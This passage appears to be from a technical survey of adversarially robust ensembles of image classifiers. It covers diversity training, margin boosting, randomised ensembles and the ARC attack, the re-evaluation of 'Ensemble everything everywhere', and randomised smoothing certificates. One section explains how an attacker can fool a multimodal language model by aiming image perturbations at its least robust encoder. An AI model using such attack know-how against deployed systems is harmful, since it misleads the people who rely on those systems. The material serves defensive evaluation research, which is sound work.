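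The ablation shows that collaboration contributes little of the lead over DVERGE. Trained only with cross-entropy on attacks against the whole ensemble, the three sub-networks already kept 56.36% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 48.72% for DVERGE and 59.25% for the full method. The factor that depends on disagreement accounts for only 0.8 of a percentage point. Most of the lead was therefore there before any sub-network took account of its peers, and must come from the rest of the training recipe.

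The strong result also needs an independent test. Three ResNet-20s have about 0.8 million weights, while the ResNet-18 that kept 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack in a 2026 paper has 11 million. The ensemble's accuracy was 7.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a gap of 4.5 points for DVERGE. Raising $\mu$ improved accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack, so PGD overstates the benefit of the new term. The missing baseline is a single network of equal size, which would take little compute to train. A ResNet-56 has roughly as many weights as three ResNet-20s and could be trained with the same optimiser, number of epochs and penalty on changed predictions.

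### Margin boosting

Boosting builds an ensemble one classifier at a time, with each new one concentrating on what the others get wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, extended it to attacked images under the name MRBoost. They look for weights $Q$ on the available classifiers that solve

$$\max_Q\;\min_{(x,y),\;y'\ne y,\;\delta}\;\big[h_Q(x+\delta)\big]_y-\big[h_Q(x+\delta)\big]_{y'},$$

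where $[h_Q]_k$ is the weighted share of votes for class $k$. The defender chooses the weights, and the attacker chooses the image, the wrong class and the permitted change for which the margin is smallest.

They prove that this produces an ensemble with 100% robust accuracy on the training images exactly when, for every weighting of the combinations of image, wrong class and change to the image, some available classifier does slightly better than random guessing. No boosting scheme can guarantee the same result from a weaker condition.

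An ensemble can be robust even if none of its classifiers is. Suppose there are two classes, the attacker has three possible changes to an image, and each of three classifiers fails on a different one. The attacker can fool any one classifier, but two of the three are right whichever change the attacker makes, so the majority vote is correct with a margin of 1/3. An earlier boosting scheme by Abernethy and colleagues cannot use any of these classifiers, because it judges each by whether it withstands all changes to an image at once. The example suggests why whole-ensemble training can produce a robust ensemble from sub-networks that are weak alone.

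The theorem concerns training images and assumes that the learner can find the required classifier in each round. For neural networks, MRBoost relies on an approximate algorithm. The paper reports that MRBoost outperforms both other ensemble methods and larger single networks. Before relying on the result against larger networks, a builder should check the attack and the weight counts used in each comparison. The paper also introduces a margin-maximising form of cross-entropy loss, which improved adversarial training of single networks as well, so the equal-size baseline for an MRBoost ensemble should use it too.

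### More sub-networks, lower robust accuracy

Yu and colleagues attacked DVERGE ensembles that had also gone through adversarial training, and found that adding more sub-networks lowered robust accuracy. This suggests that combining sub-networks does not help in general. The perturbation limit was 0.03, the sub-networks were ResNet-20s, and the first three columns of accuracies are for averaged probabilities.

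| Sub-networks | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack | MORA | MORA, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.78 | 42.70 | 42.65 | 38.24 |
| 5 | 86.09 | 40.85 | 40.75 | 36.01 |
| 8 | 86.69 | 39.40 | 39.35 | 34.03 |

When the ensemble averages probabilities, the attacks give robust accuracies within 0.1 points of each other, so a weak attack cannot explain the decline. This agreement also suggests that AutoAttack is more reliable on adversarially trained ensembles than on those with diversity training alone, except under majority voting, where it still overestimates robust accuracy by up to 1.7 points.

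In Yu and colleagues' results, larger ensembles gained 2.9 points of natural accuracy and lost 3.3 points of robust accuracy. They conclude that larger ensembles can harm robustness, but the ensembles may only have moved along the usual trade-off between the two. The cause may be the DVERGE loss, which trains each sub-network on images made from all the others. If the trainer adds one term for attacks on the sub-network itself, that term is one of three in an ensemble of three and one of eight in an ensemble of eight, so the share of ordinary adversarial training shrinks as the ensemble grows.

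A rough calculation with the figures of Yang and colleagues supports this reading. When they added DVERGE to the adversarial training of their eight sub-networks, natural accuracy rose by 5.6 points and robust accuracy fell by 8.1, or about 1.4 robust points for each natural one. At that rate, the ensemble of eight in the table could give up its extra 2.9 points of natural accuracy and reach about 43.6% robust accuracy, one point above the ensemble of three. The decline in robust accuracy is then mostly a trade for natural accuracy. This is still a poor result for 2.7 times as many weights, since a larger single network usually improves both.

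The decline may also depend on the training recipe. In *Learning from Peers*, DVERGE's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.27% with three ResNet-20s to more than 47% with the two larger ensembles, while its natural accuracy fell by about a point. To settle the question, someone would have to train ensembles and single networks of each size at several strengths of adversarial training, then compare their robust accuracy at equal natural accuracy.

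### The weakest encoder in multimodal models

Ensembles are also used in some language models that take images as input. These models have several image encoders side by side, each of which turns a picture into a list of vectors for the language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that an ensemble of encoders is limited by its least robust member.

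*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports the same effect. With one robust encoder, the model scored 93.21 at a limit of 4/255. Adding FARE, a moderately robust encoder, lowered the score to 64.76. Adding CLIP, a widely used encoder without adversarial training, lowered it to 18.07. These scores are close to those of the weaker encoders alone. On an image-captioning test in the 2026 paper, at the same limit, FARE scored 67.22 and CLIP 12.86.

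The margin inequality for averaged scores does not apply here, because the language model receives the vectors from every encoder rather than an average of their scores. An attacker can aim the whole perturbation at CLIP and change its vectors drastically, and the language model has not learned to discount them.

Saligrama and Leclerc did better with a similar mixture. They joined the features of a network trained at an ℓ2 limit of 0.4 to those of one trained at 0.05, then adversarially trained only the final layer. The result had 91.36% natural and 67.95% robust accuracy, compared with 88.30% and 68.73% for their ordinary robust network. They tested with PGD on small images, which gives weaker evidence than AutoAttack would. The practical lesson is to avoid mixing robust and ordinary networks unless the component that combines them has also been trained against attacks on the whole ensemble.

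### Keeping the ensemble out of the final model

An ensemble can also be used only during training. Hamidi and Ye (2024), in *Adversarial Training via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation of an Ensemble of Teachers*, train several large networks together with a small one, which learns to reproduce their combined logits. Only the small network makes predictions at test time, so the equal-size baseline is another small network.

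Each large network trains on its own attacked version of every image, and the attack includes a term that pushes these versions apart. On one CIFAR-10 image, ten such versions were on average 4.6 times as far apart as ten produced by PGD, and the strongest raised the loss slightly more than the strongest PGD version (43.7 against 43.2). Hamidi and Ye report better results than earlier ways of training small robust networks, under attacks that include AutoAttack. The method shifts the extra computation to training, where several large networks have to learn at once.

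### The current record

A single network has the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In April 2026, the top-ranked model on RobustBench was a WRN-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, with 93.68% natural accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

The second, MeanSparse, adds to the same network an operator that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which Bunzel lists as the highest. An attack that computes gradients through a smooth substitute for the operator reduced this to 73.10%, below the network's accuracy without the operator.

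No ensemble holds the record on the RobustBench leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, single networks hold the first two places, and MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of separate classifiers, is third.

The leaderboard does not show whether an ensemble is more robust than a single network of equal size. The WRN-94-16 has roughly 350 million weights and was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10. The best ensembles of ResNet-20s, with about 53% robust accuracy, have around one million weights. A direct test would divide the same number of weights as the single network among several sub-networks, train them as one model on the same synthetic images, and run the same attacks on the ensemble and the single network.

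## Ensembles inside one network and sub-networks picked at random

An ensemble of $N$ sub-networks takes about $N$ times the memory and computation of one network, both in training and at every prediction. That is practical with ResNet-20s, which are tiny, but the most robust single networks have hundreds of millions of weights, and few developers could run eight of them. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to get many sub-networks with the resources of one or two. They share layers between sub-networks, run only one sub-network per image, or treat the layers of a single network as the ensemble.

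### Ensemble-in-One

*Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2021) starts with an ordinary ResNet-20 and replaces every convolution layer with two copies, each with its own weights. On each pass, a random gate in each layer selects one copy. The selected copies form a path, which is a complete ResNet-20, and 19 layers with two copies each give $2^{19}$ = 524,288 paths. The whole network has only twice the usual weights, and each pass keeps the activations of one path in memory.

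Training aims to give the paths different weaknesses, as DVERGE does with separate sub-networks. After a warm-up on unaltered images, each step trains three randomly chosen paths as a small DVERGE ensemble, so that each path learns from images that expose the weaknesses of the other two. The trainer sums the three gradients before updating the weights because the paths share layers.

When training ends, the builder draws a single path, deletes every unused copy and trains the path for a few more epochs on unaltered images. This leaves an ordinary ResNet-20 with no randomness and no extra computation per prediction. The choice of path has little effect on robust accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 0.46 percentage points across eight paths from the same network.

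In the AAAI 2023 version of their paper, Cai, Ning and colleagues measured 10.9 hours of training for Ensemble-in-One, compared with 4.2 hours for adversarial training of one ResNet-20. DVERGE took 13.5 hours for three sub-networks and 49.3 hours for eight. Ensemble-in-One's training time grows with the square of the number of paths drawn per step, but not with the number of paths in the network.

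Only one path is deployed, so no other sub-network can cancel its gradient or outvote it. Any robustness the model has must therefore come from that path alone. The 2021 white-box results measure that robustness under 50 steps of PGD with five random starts on 1,000 test images.

| Deployed ResNet-20 | Natural accuracy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path from Ensemble-in-One | 89.0 | 52.4 | 18.0 | 3.4 |
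| One of eight DVERGE sub-networks | 87.7 | 27.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| One of three undefended sub-networks | 91.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A path is much more robust than a single DVERGE sub-network. Cai and colleagues conclude that one path also beats whole ensembles trained by earlier methods, under both white-box and transfer attacks. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, the path does beat five DVERGE sub-networks, which keep 48.9% accuracy, but not eight, which keep 57.9%. At 0.03, the path is nearly defenceless.

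The transfer results look far better. Cai and colleagues used the DVERGE researchers' test, with 30 attempts per image. At 8/255 one path kept 75.4%, with 88.3% natural accuracy. (The 2021 version of the method kept 64.1% at 0.03, after 40 epochs of final training on unaltered images instead of five.) They took the 75.4% apart in an ablation:

- An undefended ResNet-20 kept 0%.
- Training a network on altered images made from itself gave 69.8%.
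- Adding the random gates gave 70.3%, and raised natural accuracy from 84.7% to 87.3%.
- Letting the paths learn from one another's images gave 75.4%.

Most of the gain therefore comes from applying a method similar to adversarial training to one network, and the ensemble adds about five points. When ordinary adversarial training was added, the method lost its advantage and did no better than DVERGE with adversarial training.

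On CIFAR-100, one path kept 51.7% accuracy under transfer attacks at 8/255, with 65.5% natural accuracy. A ResNet-20 adversarially trained at the same limit kept 42.4%, with 49.6% natural accuracy. Cai and colleagues present this as a better trade-off than adversarial training offers, which is true against attackers who use an unrelated substitute. But they also found that attacks transfer far more easily between paths of one network than between DVERGE sub-networks, because the paths share weights. An attacker who trains a similar gated network as the substitute might do much better than in the 30 attempts.

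### Random layer sampling

Cai and colleagues also considered leaving the gates random at prediction time. They preferred a fixed path because random gates made accuracy fluctuate by one or two points, but thought that randomness might help against white-box attackers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack*, had built a defence of that kind. They store two sub-networks of the same design and make each "sampled" network by picking each layer at random from one of the two, so $L$ layers allow $2^L$ combinations. At prediction time they draw ten sampled networks and average the outputs. This method stores only two sets of weights, but its ten passes take more computation than an ordinary ensemble of eight.

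Three sampled networks train together on the error of their average prediction. For squared error, this equals the networks' average error minus the variance of their predictions. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the networks individually more accurate or by making them disagree more, and the second effect is supposed to produce the diversity.

With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, natural accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.7%. Accuracy under PGD rose from 36.4% to 70.9% at a stated perturbation limit of 0.01, and from 12.0% to 39.2% at 0.02. Lee and colleagues scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a limit of 0.01 allows a change of little more than one brightness level, half of what it allows in the other papers.

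The attack was also weak. PGD ran for ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, the same setting that made ADP look more robust than it was, and the undefended network kept more than a third of its accuracy under it. Against the defence, the attacker sampled one network, made an adversarial example for it and submitted the image to ten others. This is a transfer attack, even though the attacker has all the weights. DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the nearest decision boundary, and a change that barely fools one network seldom fools a slightly different one. This explains why DeepFool lowered the undefended network's accuracy to 0.4% but the defended network's only to 84.9%.

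In a harder test, Lee and colleagues attacked up to 15 sampled networks together. Accuracy under PGD fell from 70.9% to 60.2%. Under one-step FGSM, it fell to 58.7% with ten networks and then rose to 63.1% with 15, although using more networks gives a better estimate of the average gradient and should not weaken the attack. They describe hiding the gradient from the attacker as an advantage of the method. This amounts to gradient masking, so the 70.9% is weak evidence of robustness until someone repeats the test with EOT and many more steps.

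### What one random draw can gain

A randomised ensemble stores several complete sub-networks and runs one, picked at random, for each image. It needs the memory of all its sub-networks but the computation of only one.

The attacker knows every sub-network and the probability of each, but has to choose the altered image before a sub-network is drawn at random. Robust accuracy is therefore the probability that the drawn sub-network is right under the worst permitted change.

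Suppose is unnecessary here: a defence may pick between two sub-networks with equal probability, each of which can be fooled on a given image. If no single change to the image fools both, the attacker can fool only one of them. The defence picks the other one half of the time, so expected accuracy on that image is 50%, although each sub-network alone would score 0%. If some change fools both, the attacker uses it and expected accuracy is 0%. Any gain from random selection over a single network therefore depends on how often no single change fools both.

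The table covers every case for a defence that draws sub-network 1 with probability $\alpha \ge \tfrac12$. The last column gives an invented test set of 100 images.

| What the attacker can do within the limit | Expected accuracy on the image | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Fool neither | 1 | 35 |
| Fool only sub-network 2 | $\alpha$ | 10 |
| Fool only sub-network 1 | $1-\alpha$ | 10 |
| Fool either, but never both with one change | $1-\alpha$ | 15 |
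| Fool both with one change | 0 | 30 |

Each sub-network alone withstands all attacks on 45 images. If each is picked with equal odds, the pair scores 35 + 5 + 5 + 7.5 = 52.5%. If the 15 images in the fourth row moved to the last row, the pair would score 45%, the same as either sub-network. For two equally robust sub-networks, the gain is half the share of images on which both can be fooled, but not by the same change.

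If no two of $M$ sub-networks shared an adversarial example, picking one at random would give an expected accuracy under attack of at least $1 - 1/M$, or 80% for five, even if each had no robustness alone. Random selection therefore looks ideal for combining with diversity training. It also makes a weak attack very misleading, because an evaluation that misses the perturbations that fool several sub-networks at once will show a large gain that doesn't exist.

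Expected accuracy also covers only one attempt per image. If the defence classifies an adversarial image correctly 50% of the time, an attacker who can submit it twice has a 75% chance of fooling the defence at least once, and one who can submit it ten times has a 99.9% chance. This matters more for a spam filter, which gives an attacker many tries, than for a camera at a border gate, which may not.

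### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) gave a theoretical argument for random selection in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They treat defence as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to alter the images. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. They proved that no such equilibrium exists if both sides must choose deterministically and the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images.

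The proof depends on penalising the attacker for each alteration. A penalised attacker moves only images that lie close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The strip just inside the boundary then contains almost no images of its own class, so the defender would do better to give that strip the other label. The attacker would then do better with a different attack, and so on without end. Pinot and colleagues also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better against a penalised attacker. Without the penalty, the attacker can reach a trivial equilibrium, for example by pushing every image as far as possible towards the boundary, and the proof fails.

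Their defence, boosted adversarial training, is a mixture of two networks. The trainer uses ordinary adversarial training for the first, then attacks it and trains the second on the resulting images in the standard way. For each prediction, the defence picks one network at random, usually the first. The theorem shows that a better mixture exists but not that this method finds one, so the method has to be tested by experiment. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

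The adaptive attack used expectation over transformation (EOT). With only two networks, the attacker can compute the expected loss exactly instead of sampling. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that expected loss is the wrong objective here, even though maximising it looks like the standard way to attack a random defence, because a high average loss doesn't necessarily mean a high chance of a mistake.

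Suppose change A lowers both networks' margins to +0.1, while change B lowers network 1's margin to −0.1 and leaves network 2's at +5. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, so the average loss is 0.64 for A and 0.38 for B. An attack that maximises the expected loss therefore chooses A, which fools neither network, over B, which fools the defence whenever it draws network 1. Restarts make the problem worse. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests of boosted adversarial training, accuracy rose from 61.10% under plain PGD to 62.95% under PGD with ten random restarts, because the attacker kept the restart with the highest expected loss.

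They also proved that the attack can fail completely. In their example, two linear classifiers have margins $1+2x$ and $1-2x$, where $x$ is the change to a single pixel and $|x|$ is at most 1. The two gradients cancel at the natural image, so PGD without a random start never moves, even though $x = 1$ would bring the second margin to −1. As with majority voting, the cancellation only misleads the attacker, because the defence never averages the margins.

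### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's replacement, ARC (short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), works on the sub-networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each one it

1. treats the network as linear near the current image and finds the nearest decision boundary;
2. adds just enough of the step towards that boundary to fool this network, and rescales the total to fit the step size;
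3. keeps the new change only if expected accuracy does not rise.

The cycle repeats, usually 20 times. For two-class linear classifiers that all label the original input correctly, ARC is proven to find a change to the input that lowers expected accuracy whenever one exists.

They rebuilt boosted adversarial training on several data sets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Networks 1 and 2 were both ResNet-20, except on ImageNet, where both were ResNet-18. The perturbation limit was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

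| | Network 1 alone, PGD | Network 1 alone, ARC | Random pair, PGD on expected loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 42.36 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 18.36 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 21.03 | 35.92 | 19.54 |
| SVHN | 53.55 | 49.01 | 65.99 | 52.01 |

On CIFAR-10, an apparent gain of 15 points in robust accuracy under PGD became a loss under ARC. When both the pair and the single network are tested under ARC, the loss is 1.7 points. Dbouk and Shanbhag report a loss of about five points because they compare the pair under ARC with the single network under PGD. Four other architectures showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy 14 to 15 points lower under ARC than under PGD.

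No new attack was needed to show that the 61.10% was wrong. Network 2 resists attacks made for network 1, but its accuracy is 0% under attacks made for network 2 itself. The defence drew network 1 about nine times in ten. An attacker can target network 2 on the 45.66% of images where network 1 withstands attack, and network 1 on the remaining 54.34%. Expected accuracy is then at most 0.9 on the first group and 0.1 on the second, or 46.5% overall. The same calculation is worth doing for any randomised ensemble. It involves attacking each sub-network separately, testing every resulting image on all of them, and keeping the attack that lowers expected accuracy most for each image.

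In one case, on SVHN, ARC left a robust accuracy of 52.01%, although the sum gives at most 49.2%. ARC is a much better attack than PGD on the expected loss, but its figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed MRBoost, independently broke the same defence in 2022. They traced the failure to a mismatch between the attack, which combined the two networks' logits, and training, which had combined their predictions.

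Dbouk and Shanbhag then tried random selection with sub-networks from other training methods. Three DVERGE sub-networks each classified about 87% of the images correctly when the attack targeted another of the three. If no perturbation fooled more than one of them, random selection would classify about two thirds of the images correctly. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 43.36% under PGD on the expected loss, nearly as high as with adversarial training, but 14.88% under ARC. Low transferability of attacks on one network again did not rule out shared adversarial examples.

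Networks that were adversarially trained separately did best. In an ℓ2 test, each ResNet-20 had about 62% robust accuracy, and picking at random from eight of them added less than three points. Saligrama and Leclerc gained 4.35 points at nearly the same ℓ2 limit by averaging eight ResNet-18s, which takes eight times the computation per prediction. The networks and attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but random selection may keep a good part of the small gain from averaging. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommend a set of separately trained networks like this as the baseline for any new randomised ensemble.

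### When random selection beats a fixed classifier

The failure of one recipe left open whether random selection can work at all. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) sets out a theory of when randomisation helps and how to choose the probabilities. For two sub-networks, the table of cases above already answers both questions. Let $b$ be the share of images on which only sub-network 1 holds, $c$ the share on which only sub-network 2 holds, and $d$ the share on which each can be fooled but no change fools both. If $a$ is the share on which both hold, expected accuracy is

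$$a + \alpha\, b + (1-\alpha)(c+d), \qquad \alpha \ge \tfrac12.$$

This is linear in $\alpha$, so the best choice is either equal odds or always using sub-network 1. Equal odds are better when $c + d > b$, that is, when the images on which only the weaker sub-network resists attack, plus those on which the attacker must choose which sub-network to fool, outnumber the images on which only the stronger one resists attack.

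Boosted adversarial training does badly on this condition. Network 2 has no robustness, so $c = 0$, and $d$ would have to exceed the roughly 42% of images on which network 1 is robust. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's sweeps under ARC, the best probability of picking network 1 was always 1, which means never using network 2. Their search with the weaker attack had found an optimum near 0.9. With two sub-networks, an optimum strictly between one half and 1 cannot occur under a perfect attack unless all choices in that range are equally good, so a defence paper that reports one has probably used a weak attack.

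The condition favours sub-networks that are about equally robust and fail on different images or to different changes. The 2023 paper introduces BARRE, a training method for this purpose that adds networks by boosting. It reports that BARRE matches the robustness of adversarial training and MRBoost with a fraction of their computation. The claimed gain is therefore in computation, which is more modest than what Pinot and colleagues claimed. The paper also reports that a larger adversarially trained network can match MRBoost in both robustness and computation, which counts against MRBoost's reported advantage over larger single networks.

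### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* described an ensemble inside one network and reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for perturbations of up to 8/255, without adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks at the time reached 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the ensemble's accuracy to about 78% and 51%.

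Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence makes four copies of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour, then scales the copies back up and stacks them as one input with 12 channels. A ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet then learns to classify the stack. They took the idea from the human eye, whose small constant movements mean that the brain never receives exactly the same picture twice.

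The sub-networks are the layers, and a small linear classifier on each of many layers predicts the class from that layer's activations. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the last layer classify a picture of a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly classify it as a dog. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on late ones.

Finally, a combination rule called CrossMax merges the layers' logits so that no single layer can dominate the result. In this made-up example, an attack has made layer 3 give "dog" an extremely high logit for an image of a cat.

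| | cat | dog | frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Average logit | 3.0 | **8.7** | 0.7 |
| CrossMax | **0** | −1 | −2 |

CrossMax subtracts each row's highest value from the row, which gives (0, −2, −5), (0, −1, −3) and (−20, 0, −19). It then subtracts each column's highest value from the column, which changes only the frog column, to −2, 0 and −16. The score for each class is the median of its column. Averaging gives dog and CrossMax gives cat. (For layers of one network, the rule takes the third-highest value instead of the median.)

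The rule also makes the defence hard to attack by gradient. Each class's score depends only on the layer that holds the middle value and the layers that supplied the maxima. The other layers contribute nothing to the gradient, and a small change to the image can change which layer holds the middle value. Fort and Lakshminarayanan counted this shifting as an advantage.

The evidence for their headline results was weaker than it first appears. The 72% is the result for three complete defences, trained separately and combined with CrossMax again. It was measured on 128 test images, so its standard error is about four percentage points. One such network alone had 53.12%. The 48% on CIFAR-100 was measured on 512 images. The attack was the version of AutoAttack for randomised models.

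### The re-test and the reply

In November 2024 Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported that a stronger attack reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. Before the NeurIPS conference in December, Fort tried and failed to reproduce their result, and found a bug in their code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the changes added up. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured total changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four, with a theoretical maximum of 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake within days.

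They then worked with Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who had attacked the defence separately, and published a corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. According to this version, the old perturbations were ten times too large. The new results use 100 test images and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
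|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' logits | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, up to 100 draws and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Worst case with a second attack, based on APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the attack. Adversarial examples made against this easier target worked better on the real defence than a direct attack did, which shows that CrossMax had been masking the gradient rather than supplying the robustness. The layers had joint weaknesses even with CrossMax in place, so the early layers' resistance to attacks on the last layer gave little protection.

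The team also ran a check that other testers can reuse. They retrained the last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation on the modified model. The evaluation found an adversarial example for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to measure the original model's robustness.

In a note dated January 2025, Fort accepts that the defence has some vulnerability to attacks within the limit but maintains that its robustness is "non-trivial". With classifiers on all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, a stronger model than the released demonstration that the team had attacked, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Fort also objects to how the field counts successful attacks, arguing that if a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, the model is not wrong to change its answer too. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed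 the audience two successfully attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes to choose from, most people made the same mistake as the model.

The objection may be right about some images, but two pictures and a short list of answers aren't enough to tell how many. The team published examples of their own successful attacks, and only some looked like the target class. They also point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, produced interpretable perturbations but had little robustness.

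The corrected version appeared after Fort's note and thanks Fort for finding the bug. Its results are closer to Fort's than the two titles suggest. On CIFAR-100, Fort reports robust accuracy above 20% and the team reports 13.6%, though on different models, while the original claim was 48%. The corrected attack did not cover the versions with adversarial training or the model behind the 72%, whose weights and training code were not public. The team's model fell from 61.8% under AutoAttack to about 11% under the corrected attack, which is strong evidence about the method but doesn't give the exact figure for the larger combination.

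Attack code can contain errors, just as defence code can. The team therefore had the attack save its adversarial images to disk, and a separate short script loaded them, measured their distance from the original images and ran the unmodified defence on them. Anyone evaluating an ensemble could do the same with almost no extra work.

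## Ensembles whose robustness is proved

Testing "Ensemble everything everywhere" took several rounds of attack and correction, and the final figures are still only upper bounds on its robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that also covers attacks not yet invented, so better attacks cannot lower a certified accuracy the way they lowered ADP's measured accuracy from 48% to 0%.

Combining certified networks can invalidate the proof of robustness. A cascading ensemble runs its networks in order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal et al., 2022) shows that such a cascade can count as certified at an image even though a permitted change alters its answer. Suppose network 1 classifies an image as a dog but cannot certify that answer, and network 2 certifies cat, so the cascade returns cat. After a permitted change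 to the image, network 1 may be able to certify dog, and the cascade then returns dog. Both certificates are valid, but each covers only its own network's answer, not which network's answer the cascade returns.

### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used certificate for large networks comes from randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into a new one that answers with the class the original chooses most often when random noise is added to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image as follows:

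1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, make 100 noisy copies in this way, and take the classifier's most frequent answer as the candidate class.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the classifier chooses the candidate.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound $p_A$ on the true frequency, which holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return the class and a guaranteed radius. Otherwise abstain.

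If $p_B$ is an upper bound on the frequency of any other class, the answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The procedure uses $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate class, the lower bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. An attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can move each value by about three brightness levels.

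The proof shows that, among classifiers that choose the candidate class with frequency $p_A$, the easiest to fool has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change, at a distance of exactly $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the image. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the class frequencies alone.

The number of copies limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies predict the same class, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8$\sigma$, so a radius of 1 cannot be certified with $\sigma = 0.25$. More noise raises this limit but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 smoothed with $\sigma = 0.25$ had 67% natural accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, it had 44% natural accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.

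The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so that classifier can be an ensemble. The noise must be added to the image before it reaches the sub-networks, so the noise EnResNet adds inside its residual blocks gives no such certificate.

### Why averaging enlarges the radius

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, pass each noisy copy of the input through $k$ networks, average their logits and count how often the ensemble predicts each class. The networks share an architecture and a training method and differ only in their random seeds.

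A network's margin varies around a mean across the noisy copies of one image. Averaging networks leaves the mean roughly unchanged and lowers the variance by the formula given earlier, most of all when the networks are weakly correlated. The lower variance gives a larger certified radius. If the margin is normally distributed with mean $c$ and standard deviation $s$, and only one wrong class competes, the correct class wins on a share $\Phi(c/s)$ of the copies. The radius is then $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\Phi(c/s)) = \sigma c/s$, so halving $s$ doubles the radius.

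With $\sigma = 0.25$, $c = s = 1$ and a correlation of 0.5, one network has a radius of 0.25. An ensemble of three has a radius of 0.31, an ensemble of five 0.32, and an ensemble of ten 0.34. The radius cannot exceed 0.35 however many networks are added, so three networks achieve more than half of the possible gain.

Averaging helps only where the mean margin is positive. If the networks are wrong on average, a lower variance makes the ensemble wrong more consistently. Unlike the gains from diversity training, the gain from averaging does not depend on how an attacker behaves, because the defender chooses the distribution of the random noise.

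### Gains by number of networks

Horváth and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 test images with ensembles of up to 50 ResNet-20s trained on noisy images with $\sigma = 0.25$.

| Networks | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
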